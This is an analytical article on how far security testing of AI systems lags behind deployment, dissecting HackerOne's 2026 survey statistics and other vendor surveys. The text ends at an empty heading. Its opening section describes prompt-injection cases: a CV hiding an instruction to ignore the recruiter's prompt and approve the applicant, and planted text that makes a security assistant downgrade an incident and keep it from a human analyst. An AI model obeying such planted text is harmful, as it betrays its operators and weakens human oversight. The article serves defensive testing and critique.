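# How far security testing lags behind AI deployment in organisations

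## What counts as an AI system, a security test and coverage

Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of their ordinary work, from answering customers to writing code and sorting job applications. Each use gives attackers a new target, and security teams must find the weaknesses first. Several surveys suggest that organisations are adding AI faster than they test it. The best-known figure, a gap of 28 percentage points, comes from HackerOne (2026), a company that sells security testing. Such claims depend on the share of AI systems that have been tested, but both the number tested and the total are hard to count.

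### What an organisation runs

An AI system is a model together with the software, data and permissions through which an organisation uses it. The model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction or text. What the model can see and do depends on the rest of the system. An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the parts that shape an agent's behaviour: the code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompts, and any connected tool servers (programs that offer the model functions such as reading or writing files).

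The easiest way to get an AI system is to buy an assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot. The supplier runs the model and the software, and the customer decides who may use it and which files it can reach. A firm with developers can instead build its own product around a supplier's model, which it calls through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to send requests to another. The firm then owns the prompts and the document store but not the model. Some organisations train their own model, often to predict something from their own records. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on adapting standard security controls to AI, gives credit underwriting and résumé review as examples of predictive AI. An agent may use a bought model or one trained in-house, but it differs from the other systems in having tools that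 let it query a database, send an email or run a script with little human supervision.

Tools matter because of prompt injection, a weakness specific to language models in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiting tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may obey because it has no firm boundary between the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness, and advises operators of tool-using systems to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Bozdemir's HackerOne article, *AI Security Testing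 Is the Maturity Milestone for Modern Organizations*, similarly ranks deployments, from a marketing chatbot that uses public data, through a support assistant that reads customer records, to an agent that runs database queries and scripts.

An organisation's AI footprint is all the AI systems it runs, including any its security team doesn't know about. Counting them is awkward. For example, a company's personnel department might use Copilot to summarise CVs while its legal department uses it to search contracts. A purchasing manager would count one system, because the company has one product from one supplier, but a security tester would probably count two, because the departments have connected it to different data with different permissions.

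The US federal government's reporting shows how much the choice of what to count can change a total. Its civilian agencies must publish yearly lists of AI "use cases", which *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), defines as specific scenarios in which AI serves an agency's work. An agency may report any of twenty common commercial uses once, however many offices rely on it, unless the use is high-impact. These include drafting documents, generating code and unlocking a phone with one's face. Agencies must list other uses individually, whether they bought the AI, built it or found it embedded in something else. Government Executive (2026) reported that, even with the allowance for common uses, 102 use cases ran on some version of Copilot.

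NASA listed 18 AI uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the increase to changes in reporting, not to any major change in use. The whole government inventory listed about 3,600 uses, most of them still in development or in pilots and roughly 9% already retired. Most of the inventory therefore falls outside a count of systems in production, meaning those in real use by staff, customers or other software. FedScoop also noted that the 2024 total, first published as 1,700, was later revised to 2,133, an increase of about a quarter.

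Few companies publish anything comparable. A security leader who is asked in a survey how many AI systems the firm runs has to choose a counting rule on the spot. No counting rule covers shadow AI, which staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge.

### Kinds of check

A company that has bought the CV-scoring tool may want to know whether it is safe. The cheapest check is a supplier questionnaire, which asks about encryption, staff access, past incidents and security certificates. The answers can reveal a missing policy or an unwelcome clause about what happens to applicants' data. But nobody attacks the tool, so a flaw that the supplier has not noticed, or prefers not to mention, stays hidden.

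A vulnerability scan examines the machines that the live system runs on. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) explains that the scanner identifies the operating system and main applications on each machine and checks them against a database of known flaws. It is quick and good at finding outdated versions, missing patches and bad settings, but it raises many false alarms. More fundamentally, it rates each flaw separately, so it may not flag anything serious even when several minor flaws together would let an intruder in. A conventional scanner's database also doesn't cover attacks made through the text an AI system reads, such as an instruction hidden in a CV.

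Penetration testers look for those combinations. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a system, under rules and goals that the testers and management agree beforehand. Someone testing the CV tool might find a forgotten trial account, log in with it, discover that the account can read the file store, and copy every job application. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that the method is valuable because it provides this kind of proof. It shows that an attacker could use a vulnerability to do harm, whereas a list of vulnerabilities records only what might be wrong. Penetration testing requires skilled labour, and NIST warns that it can damage the systems it targets.

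Yet a conventional penetration test could pass the CV tool and miss the hidden sentence. Allahbakhsh and colleagues work through a similar case, in which an AI assistant helps a company's security staff sort alerts. The attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant treats the text as a command, downgrades a serious incident and fails to pass it to a human analyst. A tester looking for stolen credentials and hijacked machines would find none. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose counting as penetration any feasible attack that makes the AI behave against the system's purpose, under a stated threat model (a description of what the attacker can reach and do). Without the requirements for a feasible attack and a threat model, any bad answer from a chatbot would count as a breach.

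AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system's behaviour as well as its software. It is the check most likely to catch a sentence hidden in a CV to manipulate the model. Testers write hostile CVs, vary the wording, and record how often the attack succeeds, because a language model's replies vary from one run to the next. An attack that works once in fifty tries has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so ten failed attempts are weak evidence of safety. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who drew lessons from red teaming more than 100 of Microsoft's generative AI products, distinguish the practice from safety benchmarking, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Their first lesson is to understand what the system can do and where people apply it.

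Much red teaming is narrower than that. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise it for mostly probing individual models and overlooking the users, software and surroundings they interact with. A red team that attacked only the model inside the CV tool would miss the forgotten trial account. The *AI Testing Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security standards, sets out tests for the application, model, infrastructure and data layers.

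Formal security testing means a planned and recorded attempt to find exploitable weaknesses in a named system. Penetration tests and AI red teaming count if someone records the target and the result, but questionnaires do not. Scans are a borderline case, and a security leader who has run one might well answer "yes, tested". The term "red teaming" can also cover tests for problems other than security weaknesses. ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* covers a survey by the testing company Applause in which 33% of organisations used red teaming, but Applause recommended it partly for finding bias and inaccuracy. A firm may have checked its chatbot for biased answers without checking it for leaks. The number of tests can also differ from the number of systems tested. By October 2024, Microsoft had run more than 80 red-team operations covering more than 100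 products (Microsoft, 2025).

Testers also use AI themselves, which makes the vocabulary more confusing. HackerOne sells "AI red teaming", which targets a customer's AI, and "agentic pentesting", in which AI agents carry out the attacks. Coverage depends only on the target, so if such agents probe a payroll database with no AI in it, the company's AI systems remain as untested as before. Some tests both use AI and target it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes automated red teaming in which one model produces the attacks, another judges the outcome, and the target is an AI application.

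### Coverage

Testing coverage is the share of an organisation's AI systems that it has formally tested. With T for the tested systems and N for all of them:

coverage = T / N

Coverage falls whenever the number of tested systems (T) grows by a smaller proportion than the total number of systems (N), even if the firm is testing more than ever. Suppose a firm had tested 4 of its 5 AI systems last year and has now tested 7 of 10. T rose by 75% and N by 100%, so coverage dropped from 80% to 70%, and the number of untested systems, N − T, rose from 1 to 3. Testing one more system would have kept coverage at 80%. When N grows, the new coverage always lies between the old coverage and the increase in T divided by the increase in N, which here is 3/5, or 60%.

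Coverage can rise even as the number of untested systems grows. A firm that goes from 5 tested systems out of 10 to 12 out of 20 raises its coverage from 50% to 60%, but its untested systems increase from 5 to 8. A firm can also raise its coverage without any testing by retiring untested systems, which may be a sensible decision. If it has tested 7 of 10 systems and retires two of the untested ones, its coverage rises from 70% to 87.5%.

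Coverage depends on how a firm counts its systems, so it can change while the firm's security stays the same. Suppose one of those ten systems is an assistant that six departments use, each with its own data. If the firm starts counting each department's use separately, N rises to 15. Coverage then falls from 70% to 47% if nobody had tested the assistant, but rises to 80% if the firm had tested it once and counts that test for all six uses.

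Coverage can be combined across firms in more than one way. Suppose one firm has tested 2 of its 2 systems and another has tested 5 of its 20. Their average coverage is (100% + 25%) / 2, or 62.5%, but pooling the systems gives 7 / 22, or about 32%. The figures differ because averaging counts the two firms equally, even though the larger one owns 20 of the 22 systems. The average is the better guide to how a typical firm behaves. Estimating the chance that a given AI system has been tested requires the pooled figure, which a pollster can calculate only if respondents give numbers of systems as well as percentages. A survey can also report the share of firms above a cut-off, as HackerOne did. With a cut-off of 60%, that share is 50% for these two firms.

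All these figures count a marketing chatbot the same as an agent that makes payments, and a one-day exercise the same as a month of test attacks. HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* therefore treats the breadth of testing separately from coverage.

### How tests age

A security test describes a system as it was at the time of testing, and the results for any software become outdated to some extent. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the New South Wales government, notes that a technology can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability, and calls for a penetration test after any significant change. AI systems change often, and their owners do not see some of the changes.

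The model is the hardest part of an AI system to monitor, because an organisation that calls a model through an API requests it by name, and the supplier may change which model that name refers to. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced one identifier from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Among nine model providers, they found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. Five of the nine document a way for customers to request a fixed version, which helps, but the supplier can still change the filters, hidden instructions or request routing used with that version.

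There is little direct evidence of how such changes affect security. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) records a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change in the supplier's infrastructure as the cause, but this is a single case, and ordinary variation between runs could explain it just as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns that some apparent drift is only noise. It also cites earlier work in which further training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training, which is a reason to retest even after updates unrelated to security.

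Changes in data and connections are easier to reason about. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence that works at launch may weaken after new documents enter the store that a model searches. New tools matter even more, because tests run when the CV tool could only score applications don't show what a hidden sentence can do now that the tool also sends emails and books interviews. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a record of each agent's tools, reachable data, credentials and memory, so that a team can see what has changed between two versions. According to the law firm Ashurst, the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, urges developers to treat major updates as new versions and test them before they go live.

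Not every change to a system invalidates every earlier test. Rewording a prompt, for example, does not undo a server patch. But a firm that counts every system it has ever tested will overstate its current coverage. Suppose the firm that tested seven of its ten systems has since added new models or tools to three of those seven and has not retested them. Its coverage is 70% according to its records, but 40% for the systems as they now run.

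## The HackerOne survey and its 28-point gap

HackerOne surveyed 303 security leaders in January and February 2026 and announced the results on 12 March. The respondents worked in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Germany, for organisations with revenue of at least $250 million. HackerOne sells AI red teaming and would gain business if security leaders decided that they test too little. That is a good reason to check the conclusions it drew from the answers, though it doesn't make the answers false.

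According to the press release, HackerOne screened for people who oversee or contribute to tracking, managing or testing their organisation's AI and machine-learning systems. On the web page for the full report, HackerOne describes the respondents more narrowly, as overseeing the security testing of those systems. Either way, the survey excludes firms where nobody does such work, which are the firms most likely to have tested nothing. Its coverage figures are therefore probably higher than those of a survey of all large firms would be.

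In the press release's methodology note, HackerOne doesn't explain how it recruited the 303 respondents, how many people declined, or how the sample divides between countries. If the sample were random, the margin of error for a figure of 66% would be about 5 points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because people who agree to answer questions about AI security may differ from those who don't.

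### What the respondents reported

The 28-point gap is the difference between the 94% of respondents who said their organisations run more AI systems than a year ago and the 66% who said they formally test 61% or more of their systems. The 61% figure suggests that respondents picked from a list of ranges. HackerOne's web page shortens "61% or more" to "most systems", which isn't quite right, since a firm that tests 55% of its systems also tests most of them. The cut-off is also coarse for firms with few systems. A firm with five systems falls below it after testing three (60%) and clears it after testing four (80%).

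Stephens's article for chief information security officers (CISOs) on HackerOne's site, *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t*, gives the most detailed public account of the survey answers. Stephens runs a security consultancy, and HackerOne also quoted him in its press release. Of the organisations surveyed, 78% had AI agents in production, 72% had AI code assistants, 66% had AI embedded in online software they subscribe to, and 55% had autonomous workflows.

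HackerOne treats eight to ten systems as a larger AI footprint, so respondents were presumably counting products or major systems, not individual uses. Some may have left out AI inside bought software. That would raise their reported coverage if they test the software they build more often than the software they buy, which seems likely.

"Formally test" is equally ambiguous. Stephens lists seven "AI security testing methods" that the survey covered: AI red teaming, automated adversarial testing, model scanning, agent guardrails, monitoring, external testing, and bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. Guardrails limit what an agent may do, and monitoring records what it does. Neither is an attempt to find weaknesses, yet a respondent could reasonably report a monitored system as tested. Stephens also reports that 54% of respondents planned to start using external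 AI-focused testing within twelve months. At most 46% could therefore have been using it already, so much of the testing behind the 66% must have been in-house.

Only 55% of the survey's respondents said they fully track shadow AI. According to Stephens, another 33% track it partially and 10% informally. A firm can report testing coverage only for the systems it knows about. If it has tested seven of the ten systems on its list, it reports 70% and clears the cut-off, but two unlisted, untested systems would bring its true coverage down to 58%, below the cut-off. Even the 55% may be too high, because a security leader who has missed an unapproved tool wouldn't know it.

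### Subtracting 66 from 94

HackerOne subtracts 66% from 94% and calls the 28-point difference the "AI Security Gap". The 94% is the share of firms that added any number of AI systems, and the 66% is the share whose testing coverage is above a cut-off. A retailer that ran four AI systems last year, runs five now, and has tested all five would be included in both percentages, even though it has no untested AI systems.

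The subtraction gives strange results when the answers change. If all the firms tested every system they had, the gap would be 94 minus 100, or minus 6 points. If only half of the firms had added AI systems and testing had stayed the same, the gap would be minus 16 points, so a slowdown in buying could close the gap without any increase in testing.

The 28% can be read as the minimum share of firms that added AI systems and currently test no more than 60% of what they run. If 66% of firms test 61% or more of their systems, the other 34% test 60% or less, assuming that everyone answered the question. Only 6% of firms did not add AI systems. If all of that 6% had low coverage, the share that both added systems and had low coverage would be 34 minus 6, or 28%. If none of them did, it would be the full 34%. HackerOne doesn't present its 28 points as a minimum, and the figure doesn't show whether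 those firms' coverage went up or down.

Nor do the answers reveal how much of its AI a typical firm tests. A firm in the 66% could be testing 61% of its systems or all of them, and a firm in the 34% could be testing none or 60%. The average across firms therefore has wide limits:

lowest average = 0.66 × 61% + 0.34 × 0% ≈ 40%

highest average = 0.66 × 100% + 0.34 × 60% ≈ 86%

The published answers are consistent with an average of 40% and with an average of 86%. At 40%, a typical firm would never have formally tested most of its AI systems, while at 86% it would be testing nearly all of them.

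The share of all AI systems tested, pooled across firms, is even less certain because firms with low coverage may run more systems. If each firm above the cut-off had two systems and had tested both, while each firm below it had ten and had tested none, average coverage would be 66%. But every 100 firms would have tested only 132 of their 472 systems, or 28%, which matches the 28-point gap only by coincidence.

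HackerOne calls the gap a "growing disconnect" in its press release and a "widening coverage gap" on its web page. Showing that the gap is widening would take coverage figures from at least two dates, and HackerOne published them for only one. The survey's question about last year concerned only the number of AI systems, so the published figures are consistent with coverage having risen at every firm where that number grew.

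HackerOne (2026) surveyed 111 security leaders that summer for its annual *Security Research Report*, in the same six countries but with a minimum company revenue of $100 million. The company warns that this sample isn't directly comparable with those of earlier years. In addition, the headline results cover the backlog of unfixed flaws rather than AI testing coverage, so they can't show whether the share of firms below 61% has risen or fallen since the winter.

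### The third of firms below the cut-off

HackerOne's web page defines the gap differently. A firm is in the "AI Security Coverage Gap" when it tests 60% or less of its AI footprint, and more than a third of the security leaders work at such firms. This matches the 34% who fall outside the 66%. It is a much better statistic than the 28 points because it describes a group of firms, roughly 103 of the 303, that can be compared with the rest.

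The 28-point gap measures how widespread testing was at one time, without comparing it with the pace of adoption. HackerOne's summaries give no reason for the 60% cut-off, and whether a firm meets it can be a poor guide to the firm's risk, because coverage gives every system equal weight. For example, a company with two AI systems is in the gap if it tests only the one that makes payments, while a company that tests seven harmless systems out of ten but skips its payment agent is outside it.

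### Attacks and vulnerabilities

Across the whole sample, 84% of respondents reported at least one AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past twelve months. This category is very broad, so the figure does not estimate how many firms suffered a breach. Stephens lists the most common types as infrastructure weaknesses, such as insecure APIs, unauthorised access and abuse of agents (51%); failures of model behaviour, including hallucinations and unsafe outputs (46%); and attacks through prompts, such as prompt injection (40%). Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, can occur without an attacker. A firm whose support chatbot invented a refund policy could truthfully answer yes, as could a firm whose own testers found an insecure API before anyone misused it.

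HackerOne's main evidence that low coverage is dangerous is that 89% of security leaders at organisations "operating in that gap" reported an attack or vulnerability. The press release gives no matching figure for the other firms. If the gap means the 34% that test 60% or less, the published numbers are enough to calculate it. Writing r for the rate among the other 66%:

0.34 × 89% + 0.66 × r = 84%

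r ≈ 81%

The comparison is therefore between 89% of firms with low coverage and about 81% of the rest, which is far less dramatic than 89% alone. About 92 of the 103 low-coverage firms reported an incident, as did about 163 of the other 200. If the low-coverage firms had reported incidents at the same rate as the others, about 84 would have done so, which means the finding depends on about eight firms.

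Chance could produce a difference of that size. Treating the two groups as random samples gives:

difference = 89.0 − 81.4 = 7.6 points

standard error = √(0.89 × 0.11 / 103 + 0.814 × 0.186 / 200) ≈ 4.13 points

95% interval = 7.6 ± 1.96 × 4.13, or about −0.5 to 15.7 points

The interval shows which true differences are reasonably compatible with the data. It runs from almost 16 points in favour of the better-tested firms to just below zero, and zero would mean no benefit. The result is borderline. HackerOne rounded its percentages, so the exact difference could be anywhere between about 6 and 9 points, and at the upper end of that range the interval would exclude zero. If "the gap" instead means only the firms that also expanded, the difference shrinks slightly, to about 7 points at the smallest possible group size. The data give some support to HackerOne's view but don't establish it, and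 the calculation accounts only for chance, not for bias in who took part.

HackerOne makes a second claim about incidents, in two versions that cannot both be true. In its press release, it says organisations that test 91% or more of their AI systems are "16% less likely" to report an incident than organisations with lower coverage. On its web page, it applies the same figure to organisations that test "most systems", its phrase there for the 66%. But the rates just calculated make that 66% only about 9% less likely to report an incident (81.4 divided by 89 is 0.915). If they were 16% less likely, their rate would be about 75%, and the rate for the whole sample would be 80% instead of the published 84%. Rounding is too small to explain the difference. The press release's version is probably the right one.

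That version is harder to assess because neither the press release nor the web page gives the number of firms testing 91% or more. If those firms made up a fifth of the sample (about 61), a 16% reduction would mean an incident rate of roughly 73%, compared with 87% for the rest, and the 95% interval for the difference would be about 2 to 26 points. If they made up only a tenth, the interval would be about −3 to 30 points, which includes zero.

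The one-in-five case would also help HackerOne because firms with 61% to 90% coverage would then have an incident rate of about 85%, and incidents would fall steadily as coverage rose, from 89% to 85% to 73%. A steady decline is better evidence than a difference at one cut-off. That difference is weaker evidence if HackerOne tried several cut-offs and published the one with the largest difference, and it is unclear from the published material whether it did.

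### Does testing prevent incidents?

HackerOne describes the 16% as "demonstrating that coverage reduces likelihood", but a survey that questions each firm once can't easily support that causal claim. Testing could prevent incidents, since a firm that finds and fixes an insecure API won't later lose data through it. But firms with high coverage may also differ from the rest in ways that would produce the same pattern.

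The most obvious difference is the number of AI systems. A firm with two systems can test everything more easily than a firm with ten, and it gives attackers fewer targets. For any firm with ten systems or fewer, "91% or more" means every system, since nine out of ten is only 90%. Suppose that testing does nothing and each system independently has a 30% chance of an incident each year. A firm with two systems then has a 51% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.7²), while a firm with nine has a 96% chance (1 − 0.7⁹). If the firms with two systems are more likely to test everything, high coverage will go with fewer incidents even though the tests are useless.

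The 30% figure is invented, but the survey contains a sign of the same effect. Firms with eight to ten AI systems reported 82% more types of attack than firms with two. HackerOne evidently asked how many systems each firm runs, and could therefore compare high and low coverage among firms with similar numbers of systems. If the difference remained, the case for testing would be much stronger.

Firms that test nearly everything may also have larger security budgets. They might patch faster, restrict what their agents can reach and train their staff better, and any of these could reduce incidents without AI testing. The same person also reported both the coverage and the incidents, so an optimistic respondent might overstate how much the firm tests and understate how much went wrong.

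Other effects could instead hide a benefit of testing. Because the survey includes vulnerabilities as well as attacks, a flaw found in testing counts as an incident. If two firms have the same flawed chatbot, the one that tests it and finds a prompt injection will report an incident, while the one that never tests will report none. HackerOne's own bug-bounty data for 2025 fit this, with valid reports of prompt injection up 540% in a year when the number of customer programmes with AI in scope rose 270%. If testing inflates the incident count at well-tested firms, its protective effect is larger than it appears in the survey.

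Timing can blur the result too. The survey covers incidents from the past twelve months but records a firm's coverage at the time it answered. A firm that suffered an attack in June and tested all its AI systems in response would appear in January as having both high coverage and an incident. Another firm that had a quiet year by luck and tested everything in December would make testing look more effective than it was.

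Stephens reports that organisations using more testing methods also report more attacks and higher costs. Read the way HackerOne reads the coverage result, this would mean that testing causes attacks. Stephens instead attributes the pattern to scale, since firms with more AI need more kinds of test. That is a sensible explanation, but if scale can explain this pattern, it might also explain why firms with higher coverage have fewer incidents, so HackerOne should be more careful in interpreting the coverage result.

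### The cost figures

According to HackerOne, organisations in the gap have annual remediation costs (for repairing flaws and cleaning up after incidents) 70% higher than organisations that test nearly all their AI systems. The comparison leaves out the firms in between, which usually gives a bigger difference than comparing one end of the scale with everyone else.

HackerOne's explanation, quoted from Stephens, is that flaws cost more to fix the longer a firm waits to test. This is reasonable, since a developer can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon before launch, but after launch other software may depend on them. But the number of systems could again account for the result. HackerOne found attack costs 2.4 times as high at firms with eight to ten AI systems as at firms with two. On a straight line between those points, a firm with five or six systems would have costs about 70%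 above a firm with two. Attack costs and remediation costs may not rise together exactly, but a modest difference in the number of systems could produce most of the 70% without any difference in testing.

A firm deciding whether to test more would also need to know what the testing costs, because the comparison covers only remediation. A company that saves $700,000 a year on repairs by spending $1 million on tests has lost money, unless the tests also prevent harm that doesn't appear in its repair bills.

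If the 2.4-fold figure refers to total yearly attack costs, it suggests that risk grows more slowly than the number of AI systems. Going from two systems to between eight and ten multiplies the number by four to five, so if costs rise only 2.4-fold, the cost per system falls by 40% to 52%. HackerOne presents the figure as evidence that risk "compounds" as deployments grow and says that exposure can increase disproportionately. That could be true if "attack costs" means the cost of each attack, because firms with more AI also reported more attacks. HackerOne doesn't specify in its press release which it means.

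HackerOne also describes "organizations expanding" from two systems to eight or ten, but it questioned each respondent only once, so it must have compared firms with few AI systems to different firms with more. Those firms may also differ greatly in size, because the survey required revenue of at least $250 million and set no upper limit. A multinational bank probably has more AI systems than a regional manufacturer, and also more customers to notify and more lawyers to pay when something goes wrong. Stephens reports an estimate that each additional AI system is associated with about $300,000 in additional risk, but for the same reason, a manager can't assume that cancelling one system would save that amount.

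The reported costs are surprisingly high. Stephens gives a median of about $803,000 per attack, and about 72% of the organisations that had an AI-related attack or vulnerability put the total financial impact over twelve months at $1 million or more. Since 84% of the sample had one, about three in five of all respondents reported losing at least $1 million in a year to a category of events that includes hallucinations. Large companies may lose that much to AI failures, but neither Stephens nor the press release explains how respondents worked out the sums, whether from invoices or from a guess at staff time and lost business.

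### How 89% changed its meaning

The press release's headline, "89% of Organizations that Lack Testing Report More Frequent AI-Related Attacks", is a poor summary of the finding. Firms in the gap don't necessarily lack testing, since they may test up to 60% of their AI systems. And 89% of them reported an attack or vulnerability in the past year, not an increase in attacks.

The technology news site IT Brief New Zealand then misreported the figure. Its article *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) says that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI systems. A few paragraphs later, the article contradicts this. It says that two-thirds of respondents formally test 61% or more of their systems, and it correctly gives 89% as the share of firms in the gap that reported an attack or vulnerability. The most likely cause of the error is the headline wording,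 "89% of Organizations that Lack Testing", which can be misread as saying that 89% of organisations lack testing.

Of the 303 respondents, about 103 worked for firms that test 60% or less of their AI systems, and about 92 of those reported an incident. The article's version would put about 270 respondents at firms without comprehensive testing. That could be right if "comprehensive" meant testing 91% or more of systems and only 11% of firms reached that level, but neither HackerOne's summaries nor the article gives any such figure.

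The mistake also appears in ChannelLife US's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026), which has the same text, including the sentence about comprehensive testing. Anyone searching for confirmation could take this one article on two sites for two independent reports.

Both articles also credit the new research with finding that valid AI-related vulnerability reports have more than tripled since 2024. Bozdemir attributes that figure to HackerOne's 2025 report, which used data from its platform and a separate survey of 99 customer representatives. The figure concerns flaws that researchers submitted to HackerOne's customers, so it isn't a result of the 2026 survey of security leaders.

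Other coverage was more accurate. *HackerOne Research Finds AI Security Gap as Testing Lags Behind Adoption* (Seals, 2026) correctly applied the 89% to organisations with limited testing coverage. But it also repeated the claim of "a widening gap", although HackerOne had published no earlier measurement for comparison.

### What the survey does establish

The most useful result is that about a third of these security leaders said their organisations formally test no more than 60% of their AI systems. If the 303 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would put that share between roughly 29% and 39%. Most of the likely biases would understate the problem at large firms. HackerOne chose people already involved in managing or testing AI, and some of them may have counted monitoring as testing. Many could report only on the systems they knew about, and few security leaders have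 a reason to understate their own coverage.

The survey is also decent evidence that AI footprints are growing at large firms. With 94% of respondents reporting growth, there is little doubt about the direction, even if the sample leans towards enthusiastic adopters. But the growth could be one extra system per firm or twenty, and that number determines how many more tests a firm would need to keep its coverage steady.

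HackerOne could measure the lag directly by asking each firm how many AI systems it had in production a year ago and has now, and how many of them it had formally tested at each date. Answers from memory would be rough, and firms would define a system differently. But each firm would use the same definition for both years, so a fall in the share of systems it had tested would mean that its testing had not kept up with deployment.

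## Other industry surveys of security leaders

In surveys other than HackerOne's from 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations that test their AI, or appear to, ranges from 6% to 96%. Most of that range comes from differences in the questions, answer options and choice of respondents, though organisations also differ.

Most of the sponsors sell something that a reader worried by the findings might buy. Pentera (2026), whose software runs automated attacks on a customer's own network, commissioned a survey of 300 large US enterprises. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, designed and ran the survey for its report *The State of Cloud and AI Security 2025* (2025), and Tenable, which sells tools for finding weaknesses in computer systems, paid for it. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling how sensitive data moves between organisations, based its *Data Security and Compliance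 Risk Forecast Report* (2025) on its own survey. SandboxAQ, a company with a cybersecurity business, surveyed 102 security leaders, and Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* covers the findings. The survey by the testing company Applause, which ITPro covered, was about software development.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | Question or item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | 303 people involved in tracking, managing or testing AI systems, six countries | January–February 2026 | Share of AI systems formally tested | 66% test 61% or more |
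| Pentera | 300 US executives at organisations with 3,000 or more employees | December 2025 | "During a penetration test, where do you direct the pentesters to target/test?" | 52% chose the AI ecosystem |
| Pentera | The same 300 | December 2025 | Which "AI-related threat scenarios are being tested" in red teaming or offensive security | 4% had added none |
| Tenable, with the Cloud Security Alliance | 1,025 IT and security professionals worldwide | May 2025 | AI-specific security testing | 26% |
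| SandboxAQ, reported by Help Net Security | 102 senior security leaders, US and EU | Published July 2025 | Full security assessment focused on AI | 28% |
| Applause, reported by ITPro | Software developers and their organisations | 2025 | Red team testing in application development | 33% |
| Kiteworks | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders, ten industries | October–December 2025 | AI red-teaming | 24% overall, 6% in education |

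Pentera prints its questions beside the results. For the other surveys, the table follows the sponsor's or a news site's description of the answers.

### Pentera's 52% and 96%

The research firm Global Surveyz collected the answers for Pentera's survey from a panel of business respondents, who took about eight minutes each. All of them were vice presidents or higher in IT or security. By Pentera's own breakdown, only 19% were CISOs, 29% were chief information officers and 52% were vice presidents, although its press release, *AI is Spreading Faster Than Companies Can Secure it, CISO Survey Finds* (2026), calls it a CISO survey. Of all respondents, 43% worked in IT rather than cybersecurity. A vice president of IT may know that the firm hires penetration testers but not whether they tested its chatbot.

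Pentera asked respondents where they direct those testers, and 52% chose the "AI ecosystem" from a list of ten targets. Eight of the other nine targets were each chosen by 67% to 77% of respondents. Fewer respondents therefore direct testers at AI than at cloud servers, laptops or websites, even though all of them reported some use of AI. This may be partly because many firms had little AI to attack, since 82% said only selected teams or business units had adopted it.

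Pentera also asked which AI-related threats the firms test in their red teaming or offensive security programmes. Only 4% said they had not yet added any, so the other 96% must have chosen at least one of the four options. The most common choice was AI-generated phishing and impersonation (72%), followed by prompt injection and other manipulation of language models (68%), the compromise of AI accounts or services with excessive permissions or bad settings (also 68%), and unauthorised use of public AI tools (45%).

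The phishing option concerns attackers' use of AI, not the firm's own AI systems. A security team tests for this by sending employees a convincing fake email and counting how many click the link, which a firm with no AI could also do. The option on unauthorised tools is more relevant, but finding that staff paste contracts into a public chatbot is different from trying to break into a named system.

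These two options explain a good part of the 44-point difference between 96% and 52%, but not all of it. Since 68% of respondents said they test prompt injection, at most 28% (96 minus 68) can have ticked only other threats, which leaves at least 16 points unexplained. Only 52% said they direct penetration testers at AI, so at least 16% of respondents' firms, or about 48, apparently test prompt injection without doing so.

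That combination is possible because a penetration test and a red-team programme can be done under separate contracts. A respondent with a chatbot on the company website may also have counted it under "web-facing assets" or "applications" instead of the AI ecosystem.

Some respondents may have ticked boxes that did not apply to them. Elsewhere in the survey, 75% said they protect their AI with existing tools that are not specific to AI, and 33% said they have no technical security controls for it. These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents chose both. They may have taken "technical security controls" to mean controls built for AI, but it is hard to be confident in answers that make sense only on that assumption.

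Read cautiously, the survey suggests that between half and two-thirds of these large firms run adversarial tests on at least some of their AI. The 96% is not a reliable measure of how many do. Pentera blurs the two questions in a passage on insurance, where it describes the 52% as the share of enterprises that "include AI-related scenarios within their adversarial testing scope", which is much closer to the question that produced the 96%.

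Answer options also help to explain why Pentera's survey conflicts with HackerOne's on shadow AI. In HackerOne's survey, 55% of respondents said they fully track it. In Pentera's, only a month or two earlier, nobody claimed full visibility of the AI systems in use. But to claim it, respondents had to choose "We have full visibility and no Shadow AI", and few security leaders would say that no employee uses an unapproved tool. A third chose the next option down, which combined good visibility with the likelihood of some shadow AI. Many of them could have told HackerOne that they fully track it.

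### A percentage of whom?

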